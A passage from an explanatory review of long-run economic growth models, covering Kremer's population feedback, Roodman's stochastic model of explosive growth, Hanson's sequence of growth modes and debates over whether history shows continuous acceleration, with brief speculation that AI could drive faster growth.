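Australia was about as densely populated as Tasmania, despite having more than a hundred times the land. Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert. But if he adjusts for land quality there, he should also adjust for it in the other comparisons, and the table doesn't. Tasmanians also lost some technology, including bone tools, whereas technology never declines in his basic model.

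The comparison is still useful because it doesn't depend on estimates of how growth changed over time. If technology had sped up by itself at the same pace everywhere, the isolated regions would not have ended up so far apart. The comparison supports the idea that very small, isolated populations struggle to advance, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect and can't be used to estimate *B* precisely.

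### Why the loop broke

The feedback could not have continued in this form even if families had wanted it to, because women can have only so many children. Ediev attributes the rapid population growth of recent centuries mainly to the fall in deaths, especially among children. Once few children die, preventing the remaining deaths adds little growth.

Kremer's fuller model allows for this limit. In it, population takes time to respond to income, while technology improves faster as the number of people rises. Eventually population can't keep up with technology, and income per person starts to climb. Kremer assumes, from evidence on fertility, that higher income raises population growth in poor societies but lowers it in rich ones, so population growth slows once income is high enough.

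This is the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman cites. Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) notes that the rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Most of the world needed no such mechanism, and Ediev points to surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

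Kremer's model assumes that births fall at high incomes but doesn't explain why. Oded Galor and David Weil tried to explain it in 2000 with what they called unified growth theory, a single model meant to cover the Malthusian era, the industrial revolution and the demographic transition. In their model, a larger population gradually speeds up technological change. Rapid change makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with new methods. Parents then spend more on educating each child and have fewer children. A more educated population improves technology faster still, so income keeps rising while population growth falls.

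Other explanations overlap with this one. When wages rise, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children, and better-paid work for women has the same effect. Economists can explain why the loop broke without settling on one cause, because in each explanation extra income goes to something other than extra children. Which cause is right matters more for whether birth rates might recover. A theory that reproduces a known sequence of events deserves less credit than one that predicted it.

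Jones went further than most in fitting such a model to historical figures. In his 2001 simulation, which starts in 25,000 BCE, technology and family size both respond to the economy. The number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold by the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and another factor of 4 arises because old ideas help people find new ones. The remaining factor of 245 comes, in the simulation, from better property rights, meaning that societies devoted a larger share of their resources to rewarding inventors.

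That last factor depends on the model, but it shows how much Kremer's account could leave out. He assumes that research productivity per person stayed roughly constant over the long run. If societies became much better at rewarding invention as they grew, those institutional changes explain some of the correlation between population and growth. Population would still have mattered, but without those changes a larger population would have sped up growth much less.

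### Steady growth at the frontier

The end of the population explosion leaves another puzzle. World population has grown about fivefold since 1900. If each person's contribution to technological growth had stayed the same, technology should now be improving about five times as fast as it was then. Yet income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about the same rate over the whole period.

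Jones's explanation is that *φ* is below 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces a falling rate of growth. Dividing the general equation by *A* shows this. With *ψ* = 1, technology's growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{g\,p}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

where *p* is now best read as the number of researchers. As technology advances, the denominator grows. The growth rate stays constant only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset it.

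Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how fast ideas are, in their phrase, "getting harder to find." They estimated research effort by dividing American research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and compared it with productivity growth from 1930 to 2015. Effort rose greatly while productivity growth did not. Roodman reports their estimate of 1 − *φ* for the whole economy as 3.1. At that value, each time technology doubles, the country needs about 8.6 times as much research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

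If the estimate also applied before modern times, then with land's share of output at one-third and *ψ* = 1, *B* in Kremer's loop would be about zero, and population would have grown exponentially. Kremer also considers a version with capital, in which land's share might be only a tenth and *B* would be about 0.7. An estimate from twentieth-century America may be a poor guide to ancient farmers, who had many simpler inventions still to make. But the range shows that the argument for acceleration depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of a constraint land was, as well as on nonrivalry.

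The equation implies that, for now, steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. Jones therefore proposed in 2003 that population growth is the most plausible ultimate source of steady economic growth. By Bloom's estimate, 1% annual growth in technology requires research effort to grow by 3.1% a year.

Roodman is not convinced by Jones's theory, because population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person barely changed. The theory can accommodate this, since research effort can grow faster than population if a larger share of people become researchers, and American firms also use ideas from abroad. But then it is something of a coincidence that the rising share of researchers offset slower population growth and kept income growth steady. The share also has a ceiling, so it can't offset slower population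 growth forever.

If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would continue to improve, but more and more slowly. With research effort constant and 1 − *φ* at 3.1, an initial growth rate of 1% a year would halve in about 32 years. A shrinking population would slow progress further.

The only link missing from the old feedback is the one from output to population. Roodman points out that growth can accelerate even while returns to research fall, provided that output feeds back into all the inputs, including people. Societies can still spend extra output on educating more researchers, but the size of their population limits how many they can have. Further acceleration by this route would require another way to turn output into research effort, which AI systems able to do research might provide.

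## Roodman's model of accelerating growth with chance

Roodman links the acceleration of history to the size of the whole economy, rather than to the number of people as Kremer did, because he thinks output better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. His technical paper dates from June 2020 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. It is the most careful statistical case for one continuous acceleration, partly because Roodman measures where his own model fails.

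### Why shocks spoil an ordinary fit

Kremer used least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. His version did not account for how shocks compound when *B* is positive.

Suppose a plague shrinks an economy by 10%. Under exponential growth, the economy stays 10% below the path it would have followed. If *B* is 0.55, the smaller economy's growth rate is also about 6% lower, for example 1.41% a year instead of 1.5%, so it falls further behind. A lucky economy pulls further ahead in the same way. Over centuries, small shocks lead to very different outcomes, including some extremely early take-offs.

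Least squares handles this inconsistently. If its equation holds over five years, applying it twice gives a ten-year forecast in which a shock in the first five years changes growth in the next five. But when the data are ten years apart, least squares applies the equation once, with a single independent error, which gives a different forecast. The gaps in Roodman's data range from nine years to 5,000, so he needed a method that works for any gap.

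To measure the difference, Roodman simulated many histories with a true *B* of 0.552, sampled them at the same relative spacing as the real data, and estimated *B* with both least squares and his own method. The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his method, and were slightly too high on average. His method was bound to do better because his own model had generated the histories, but the test shows how much less precise least squares can be.

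### Adding chance at every instant

Roodman borrowed his solution from finance, where economists model prices that move randomly at every instant. If *Y* is world output, its change over an instant *dt* is

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y\cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

The term *sY*<sup>1+*B*</sup> represents reinvestment with a scale effect, as in the simple equation for hyperbolic growth. When *δ* is negative, the term *δY* represents depreciation, as tools wear out, people die and knowledge gets lost. The last term represents chance, where *dW* is one step of a continuous random walk and *σ* sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes *Y* and therefore all later growth.

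Roodman chose the square root for convenience. With it, the quantity *Y*<sup>−*B*</sup> follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951. Output becomes infinite when that quantity reaches zero. Roodman calls this an explosion, and Feller's solution lets him calculate its probability and timing directly. An explosion is more extreme than Davidson's threshold of 30% annual growth. But *B* now governs both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, so the model may misestimate how random history is.

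Each run of the equation is a possible history. Of 20 runs that Roodman plotted starting in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE.

### Why steady growth is hard to produce

To justify using a single equation, Roodman also studied a fuller model without chance, in which output depends on technology, capital, population, skills and a fixed stock of natural resources. Reinvested output increases the first four, and depreciation reduces them. As the economy approaches an explosion, these four inputs accelerate together, and each comes to follow an equation much like the single one.

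The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, instead assumes that technology and labour grow at constant rates set outside the model. It settles into steady growth because of that assumption.

Roodman gives an example in which reinvestment increases technology along with the other inputs. An economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. In the next generation, each input gains 4 units and rises from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

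An economy that stands still is unstable too. At some size, reinvestment offsets depreciation. A slightly larger economy reinvests more than it loses and begins to grow, while a slightly smaller one shrinks. Roodman simulated two economies that started with the same population but differed by 0.3% in their other inputs. The poorer one decayed, while the richer one barely changed for a long time and then exploded around 1800, a date he had arranged through his choice of starting values.

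Roodman concludes that if every input is itself produced, constant growth requires an exact balance that real economies are very unlikely to have. Growth normally either speeds up towards infinity or gives way to decline.

How general this is depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the new technology that a unit of research spending buys is proportional to *A*<sup>*φ*</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology. (This *φ* differs slightly from the one in Kremer's equation, because the research input is now spending, not people.) If technology has no net effect on how well output turns into the other inputs, Roodman's condition for instability becomes

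$$\varphi > -\frac{1-L}{L}$$

where *L* is the share of natural resources in production. He sets *L* at 0.1, so *φ* must be above −9. Converted to these units, Bloom's estimate for the United States is about −3, which easily meets the condition. With *L* at one-third, however, *φ* would have to be above −2, and Bloom's estimate would fail. One-third may suit a farming economy, but it seems too high for the modern one that Bloom studied, so this combination may never have occurred.

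The assumption that every input responds to output is more questionable. If an important input grows independently of output, the economy can settle into steady growth. Since the demographic transition, extra output has not reliably produced extra people. Roodman allows for this by having better technology shift investment from the number of children to their education, but he calls the strength of that effect arbitrary. His argument that all inputs depend on output is more convincing over 10,000 years than over the next 50.

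### The estimates

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of his output series. Two include three very early observations, and two start in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version uses yearly figures after 1950 and the other uses figures about ten years apart.

| First observation | Data after 1950 | *B* (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) |
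| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) |

He mildly prefers the last version. It leaves out the time before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. It also avoids a problem with yearly data, in which output often dips below its trend and then recovers. The model uses only the current level of output, so these swings can make the scale effect look weaker than it is.

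For a given starting date, switching from yearly to ten-yearly data makes the median explosion date 19 or 26 years earlier. That shift is around two or more standard errors, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty about the date.

In all four versions, the test strongly rejects exponential growth. But exponential growth here means a single constant growth rate for the whole period, which few people would defend. The test doesn't rule out a series of growth modes, each with its own rate.

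A *B* of 0.55 corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so research spending had roughly constant returns over the long run. Roodman accepts that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years, but sees no clear trend over the longer period. Under his conversion formula, Bloom's much lower recent estimate of *φ*, −3, would imply a *B* of only about 0.15, and each doubling of the economy would raise the growth rate by 11% instead of 46%. If research keeps getting harder, as it has since 1930, acceleration should be much weaker.

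Roodman also tested whether errors in the ancient figures could explain his results. When he cut the earliest output figures to 37% of their original values, with smaller cuts for later dates, the median moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising the earliest figures to 2.7 times their original values, again with smaller changes for later dates, moved it to 2043. However, each test moves all the ancient figures in the same direction, so neither covers an error at a single date. For example, Kremer's population estimate for 5000 BCE may be several times too low, which would change when growth appears to have sped up.

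Replacing Roodman's income estimates with De Long's had a somewhat larger effect, moving the median explosion date from 2031 to 2022 when both series ended in 2000. The 2031 figure is itself a reason for caution, because extending Roodman's own series from 2000 to 2019 moved the median back 16 years, to 2047.

The model also fits less well than it first appears. Most of the observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, but Roodman chose the parameters to fit those same observations, and the simulated histories vary enormously.

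A stricter check is to find each observation's percentile among the outcomes the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly and show no pattern over time. In the preferred version, the percentiles are consistent with an even spread, although a sample this small would reveal only large departures. But neighbouring percentiles are correlated (*p* = 0.007), so the model is wrong in the same direction for long stretches.

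### Two extreme probabilities

When fitted to the full series, with annual data for recent years, the model implies a 97.8% chance that early humans' economy never takes off. Reinvestment offsets depreciation at a world output of about $77 million a year. Roodman puts output in 1 million BCE at $50 million, so it tends to shrink unless lucky shocks push it above that threshold. Only one of his 99 simulated histories took off.

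One explanation is that humanity was lucky. Only people whose ancestors escaped decline can study the question, so their existence does not show that escape was likely. Roodman's other explanation is that the model is badly incomplete. It applies the same parameters before and after humans developed language, and a single equation for output cannot represent the Malthusian balance between population and income.

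The second explanation seems better, because the estimate is so sensitive to the choice of data. Using ten-yearly instead of yearly data after 1950 reduces it from 97.8% to 61%, though the spacing of recent data should not affect an estimate about the prospects of *Homo erectus* this much. If the series starts in 10,000 BCE, when output was already far higher, the preferred version puts the chance of never taking off at about 1 in 6 billion.

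Starting from 2019, the same version gives a probability of about 10<sup>−69</sup> that output never explodes. The probability is so small because depreciation exceeds reinvestment only when output is below about $69 million, and output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion. Random shocks would have to shrink the world economy about a millionfold before it tended to decline. The equation also does not allow for *B* to fall, for population to stop responding to output, or for a resource to run out.

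The probability of no explosion is 10<sup>−69</sup> if this equation is and remains exactly right. The other three versions give values from about 10<sup>−153</sup> to 10<sup>−43</sup>. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that growth follows a different rule that allows steady growth should put the probability of no explosion at about 5%, because the model's own figure is too small to change the total noticeably.

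### Growth since 1800

The industrial era provides a better test, because Roodman could fit the model to earlier data and compare its predictions with what happened next. Using only data through 1700, he simulated growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of all three of these observations being that high would be about 1 in 1,000.

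Since 1990, actual output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicted. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from past patterns, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record suggests.

The preferred estimates can also be turned into growth rates, by entering the level of output at the start of a period and ignoring shocks:

| Period | Growth rate implied at the start | Actual average growth |
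|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

For 2019 the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but output had grown by only 2.9% since 2018. In the simple equation, the time left before an explosion is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. With *B* at 0.55, 7% growth leaves about 25 years, close to the model's median of 2047. Growth of 2.9% leaves about 62 years, which would put the explosion in the early 2080s. The earlier date therefore requires growth to more than double almost at once and then keep accelerating.

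A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Roodman had fixed a small technical inconsistency in a familiar model. The commenter thought economists already knew that such a model fits the distant past and that it failed for population once people stopped having more children as they got richer, so the fix adds nothing new on whether growth will explode.

This is largely right about the forecast, since better estimates of *B* can't show that the same equation will hold in future. But Roodman did learn something new about the past by measuring how unusual industrial growth was under a model that already allowed for acceleration and chance. The model did not fully account for that growth.

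### When growth uses up its resources

In Roodman's fuller model, a fixed stock of natural resources reduces the returns to the other inputs but does not prevent an explosion. He therefore ran another simulation in which resources regenerate by 0.1% a year but production depletes them.

At first, the slow build-up of resources brought take-off forward by about 1,000 years. Then rapid growth consumed resources much faster than they could recover. The stock plunged, and output soon fell to zero.

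This happened even though resources have only a small weight in the model. With a share of 0.1, halving the stock reduces output by about 7%, and losing 99% of it reduces output by about 37%. Only near-total exhaustion is disastrous, but output heading for infinity will exhaust any stock it depletes faster than the stock can recover.

Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. In the simulation, each unit of output does the same damage however scarce resources become, but real people could conserve what was left or switch to cleaner energy. He uses the scenario only to argue that models of accelerating growth need not end in infinite output, so an impossible prediction from the simplest version is no reason to reject them all.

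### Instability instead of a date

Roodman considers infinite output physically impossible and does not present 2047 as a forecast of when it will happen. The date depends heavily on what he measures. The model gives a median of 2175 when fitted to population and 2028 when fitted to world income per person. The income version fits badly. When it is started from 10,000 BCE, its median explosion comes before 6000 BCE.

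Roodman takes the results to mean that "the human project is intrinsically unstable". Growth could speed up enormously or collapse, and he thinks economists have paid too much attention to models that settle into a steady state. He also says the steady growth of the last two centuries might be a temporary departure from acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown.

Roodman's work supports explosion more strongly than collapse. The equation he fitted to history implies that explosion is almost certain once output has reached its modern level. The collapse comes from a separate simulation, with depletion rates that he chose for illustration and did not estimate from data. His conclusion that both are possible is a reasonable judgement about what the fitted equation leaves out, but he does not estimate how likely a collapse is.

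## Hanson's model of separate growth modes

Roodman's equation treats history as a single process in which a larger economy grows faster. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He revised the paper until December 2000, and his conclusions changed as he did so. Roodman credits him with the first study of output, rather than population, over such a long period.

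Hanson fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output between 2 million BCE and 2000 CE. Most come from De Long's preferred series, which adjusts for new kinds of goods. Before 10,000 BCE, Hanson used newer population estimates of about 10,000 people around 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

### Adding up exponentials

In the simpler version of the model, world output is the sum of several economies that grow side by side without affecting one another:

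$$Y(t) = c_1 2^{t/D_1} + c_2 2^{t/D_2} + \dots$$

Each *D* is a mode's doubling time, and each *c* sets the mode's initial size. A fast-growing mode can exist for centuries while it is too small to matter. Once it outgrows the others, the whole economy grows at nearly the new mode's rate.

Hanson's best fit has four terms. The hunting term doubles every 230,000 years, the farming term every 860 years, and the industry term every 15 years. The fourth term, which comes between farming and industry, doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 until industry overtakes it in 1903. Hanson could not easily match this term to any historical way of life. He thought the term was necessary only because the economy had moved from farming to industry more gradually than a plain sum allows. A fit with three terms was visibly much worse.

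### Letting the modes interact

He therefore replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to describe how easily one thing can replace another in production. If *x* is the contribution of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

$$C(x,y) = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

When *a* is 1, output is the sum of the modes' contributions. A higher *a* makes the modes substitutes, so output stays close to the larger contribution and growth switches quickly from the old rate to the new one. A lower *a* makes them complements, which reinforce each other, and the growth rate changes slowly.

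The total growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight on the new mode of

$$w = \frac{y^{a}}{x^{a}+y^{a}}$$

When the modes are equal in size, the weight is one-half whatever the value of *a*. When the new mode is twice as large as the old one, the weight is 84% if *a* is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for farming, but only 52% if *a* is 0.094, his estimate for industry. The industrial transition is shorter in years but far more gradual relative to the growth rate it leads to. The weight takes about 430 years, or 67 doublings of the new mode, to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with about 2,400 years, or 2.6 doublings, for farming.

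Hanson found this plausible. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, but better farming freed workers for industry, and farmers adopted many industrial techniques.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 590-fold by 2000 |

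This version has three modes and as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller.

The software developer Hal Finney questioned the last row, asking how industry could begin to dominate only around 2020 and whether it could double every 6.3 years. Hanson (2000) replied that the economy was still in the middle of the transition, so it was growing at only half its eventual rate. That fits a doubling time of about 15 years over the preceding half-century. The 590-fold growth before industry "dominates" results from the very low *a*, which makes total output in the formula about 1,600 times as large as either contribution when the two are equal.

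The 6.3-year doubling time is therefore a projection. The world economy has never sustained that rate, but Hanson's preferred forecast starts from it.

### Deriving a fourth mode

Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones in how much growth speeds up and in how many times the economy doubles beforehand. He also drew a comparison with animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years for 550 million years, or about sixteen times.

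To estimate the new growth rate, he divided the industrial doubling time by the factor from each earlier transition:

| Earlier transition | Factor by which the doubling time fell | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 152 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks |

To date the end of the industrial period, Hanson estimated how many times industry would double after it began to dominate in 2020. If it doubles as many times as farming did, about 7.6, the period lasts roughly 48 years and ends in 2067. Hunting's 8.9 doublings give 2075, and the sixteen doublings of brain size give 2120.

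Hanson also counted doublings by the total growth in output due to each mode. By that measure, industry had already gone through more doublings than either farming or hunting, and the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Only the comparison with brains gave a future date, 2072.

Across versions of his work, Hanson predicted faster growth but became more cautious about the prediction. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested a new mode within about 50 years that would double the economy in anywhere from one month to four years. By March 2000, when he announced a revised paper under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he expected a doubling time of weeks. The May 2000 version concluded that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The later version that Karnofsky quotes on Cold Takes says "could see" instead. The December 2000 abstract says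 that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

### How far the forecast moves

The narrow range of one to two weeks depends on the CES version. In the four-term sum, the ratios between successive doubling times vary from about 4 to 270. Hanson used it to get doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, and dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The four-term sum fits the output data almost as well as the CES version, so the fit doesn't show which forecasts are better.

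Changing a single input to the CES version also has a large effect. The middle three rows below each change one input and apply all three ratios again:

| Assumption | Doubling time of the fourth mode |
|---|---|
| Hanson's CES estimates | 9 to 16 days |
| Industry doubles every 15 years | 22 days to 3 months |
| Industry doubles every 24 years | 5 weeks to 8 months |
| Hunting mode lasted 200,000 years | 1.5 days to 3 months |
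| Four-term sum instead of CES | about 20 days to 4 years |

A longer industrial doubling time makes the forecast start from slower growth and also makes the jump from farming to industry smaller. A doubling time of 24 years is not an extreme assumption, since Hanson gives that figure as the average since 1980 in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

The date is even less certain. When Hanson refitted the CES version to data up to 1900, the year in which industry begins to dominate moved from 2020 to about 2060, which would delay the fourth mode by about 40 years. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, so he concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than timing.

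In the same exercise, Hanson tested how well each version predicted twentieth-century growth from data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, impressively close to the actual 37-fold, but Hanson had settled on four terms after looking at the whole series, including the twentieth century. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth.

### Two ratios and an uncertain first mode

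Only two of the ratios compare one economy with another. Karnofsky sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in timing or speed, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. A contributor to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* found it "a bit hard to swallow" that the next jump would be about as large as earlier ones.

Brain size is a weak third case. Hanson acknowledged that it isn't directly comparable with output, and it is only one of several biological measures he could have used. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, or just under eight times over the same period. If he had used mass, this comparison would have given a date of about 2070 instead of 2120.

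The evidence for a hunting mode is also thin because it depends on Hanson's first two population estimates, both of which Roodman rejected. Population doubles about every 220,000 years between those estimates and about every 250,000 years from then until 10,000 BCE, which makes constant growth look plausible. But correcting the apparent arithmetic error in the second estimate would raise it from half a million to 9.65 million. Population would then have fallen by more than half before farming began, rather than growing steadily.

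Deevey's older figures imply a doubling time of about 200,000 years for the hunting era, close to Hanson's, but only five doublings instead of nine. Using them would move Hanson's forecast based on the hunting era from 2075 to about 2052.

The method can also be tested on the last transition. Suppose someone in 1700 had known Hanson's estimates for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time by each of the two earlier ratios would have given them a new doubling time of 3.7 or 6 years, close to the CES estimate of 6.3 but well below the 15 years or more actually observed. Assuming that farming would last as many doublings as hunting, they would have predicted that the new mode would begin to dominate around the year 3230, some 1,200 years too late. That error comes from a difference of only 1.3 doublings, which would matter less today because industrial doublings are much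 shorter.

Hanson has responded to the objection that his forecast is too strange to take seriously. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, he accepted that an economy doubling every week or two sounds "crazy", but argued that accurate forecasts before the previous transitions would have sounded just as crazy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we see. These arguments are good reasons not to dismiss another jump, but they don't support a doubling time of two weeks over one of two years.

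### What could make the economy double in weeks

Hanson thought the forecast needed at least a rough explanation of what could cause such growth. Cheaper energy or land would not be enough, since people spend only a small part of their income on them, but labour receives about 70% of world income. If machines could do almost every job, manufacturers could produce as many workers as the economy needed, and human population growth would no longer limit how fast the economy grew.

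In 2004, he thought that at the existing rate of progress, programmers might take centuries to write software that could do this. He thought whole brain emulation, or "uploading", would probably work sooner, within about half a century. In this approach, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer.

His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum gives three ways such machines would speed up growth. Factories could make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one. The cost of computing had long fallen faster than the economy grew, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers, which would then improve faster.

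The article starts from a 15-year doubling time and predicts a 60- to 250-fold speed-up, with a new doubling time between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range fits the projected six-year doubling time better.

Finney asked how the forecast could be consistent with the earlier essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), in which Hanson argued that a single new technology was unlikely to produce very fast growth quickly. Almost all production needs many inputs, so if one becomes much cheaper, the others still limit growth. Even very cheap electricity would change little at first, because most of its price pays for delivery. To overcome this limit, a technology would have to improve nearly all forms of capital, including the least promising investments. Hanson thought the combined effect of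 many technologies might bring fast growth in about a century and a half.

The two positions are compatible if machines can replace almost all human labour, because labour is an input to nearly everything. But that requires much more than human-level performance at many separate tasks. An economy that doubles every two weeks must also extract materials and build machines and power stations at that pace, and Hanson's earlier point about slow physical processes still applies to all of this work.

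The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Hanson's forecast to a wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He found it hard to imagine the economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. But he said his case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously did not depend on extrapolating past growth.

### Steady growth before a jump

A century of steady growth is normal in Hanson's model, although it would be an anomaly if growth accelerated continuously. Under his model, then, steady growth is no evidence against a sudden jump.

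Hanson's explanation for the suddenness is that a new mode may not work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a version that gives chance a greater role, people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode. In either version, growth within the old mode need not speed up before the new one begins.

A new mode can also start too small to noticeably affect the totals. A sector that made up one ten-thousandth of the world economy and doubled every two weeks would at first add less than 0.2 percentage points to the annual rate of world growth, which is smaller than the ordinary year-to-year variation. If nothing slowed it down, it would be as large as the rest of the economy in about six months.

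Hanson's own scenario is more gradual because he assumed that the new mode would complement the old one as strongly as industry complemented farming. Growth is 6% in 2040, and the change in 2041 is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Growth then reaches 8% in 2042 and 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in the next four years.

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever sped up this abruptly. For each period in which output doubled, they asked whether any earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long. In two cases, apparently none had. In one, output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BCE, although every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. This is a shaky precedent for a jump without a slower one first, because population estimates for that period differ so much.

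Individual sectors may be a better place to look for early signs. Hanson noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. In 2000, he thought it at least suggestive that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. But he warned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow as they run into the limits of the wider economy, so most are false alarms.

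Steady growth counts against the CES version of Hanson's model, which predicts that the industrial transition is still under way, with annual growth rising from about 3.7% in 1950 to 5% in 2000 and nearly 6% by the mid-2020s. By Hanson's later figures, the economy has doubled every 20 years on average since 1961 but every 24 years since 1980, so growth has slowed. De Long's adjustment for new goods makes growth look faster throughout the period, but it is unlikely to turn this slowdown into an acceleration. The four-term sum, in which industry had already reached its full growth rate, is easier to reconcile with recent growth, but its forecast is much wider.

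### Falling fertility

Hanson no longer expects the industrial mode to run smoothly into a faster one. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he writes that his default forecast is now a decline lasting several centuries, with innovation pausing in about 40 years. He expects low birth rates to shrink the population and with it the economy, and innovation to fall roughly in proportion to the economy. Population would eventually recover through small, insular groups with high fertility, such as the Amish.

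He estimated how much innovation remains by assuming that the economy grows for 30 more years and then shrinks for ever. If it doubles every *D* years while growing and halves every *H* years while shrinking, all the output of the decline equals what a growing economy would produce in

$$T = D\log_2\left(1+\frac{H}{D}\right)$$

years. With *D* at 23.9 and *H* at 60, *T* is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years of growth gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Other assumptions about fertility give between 58 and 92 years.

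The economy would double about three more times in seventy-three years. In 2008, Hanson counted ten industrial doublings so far, so the eventual total would be about thirteen or fourteen. That is more than either hunting or farming had, but fewer than the sixteen he counted for brains. If the next mode needs a larger economy than those doublings would produce, the decline could start before the next mode can begin.

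Human-level AI could prevent the pause if it became cheap enough in time, because machines would replace the missing workers. Hanson thinks meeting this deadline will be "quite a challenge", even after recent progress in AI.

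## One accelerating process or several revolutions

Roodman and Hanson fitted very different equations to much the same figures. Both equations allow for very slow growth before farming and fast growth after 1800, so the most useful evidence for choosing between them comes from the millennia in between. If a larger economy always grows faster, the growth rate should have risen gradually from the first farms until industrialisation. If farming and industry were separate growth modes, the rate should have settled at a roughly steady level once farming had spread.

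Researchers would need reliable growth rates for about 5000 BCE to 1700 CE to settle the matter, but most population figures for that period are guesses. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined these figures in an online post, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Roodman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed his conclusions in the comments.

### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

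Garfinkel tests what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In Roodman's notation this is *B* = 1, the value in Kremer's simplest model.

He argues that most of the premodern data are too unreliable to support it. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

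He also objects to fitting a curve to the whole series. Suppose there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. A regression on the full record would still find that growth rises with the size of the economy, because it was small in the slow period and large in the fast one. A positive *B* for all of history is therefore consistent with either continuous acceleration or a single jump, and only the data from before the jump can distinguish them.

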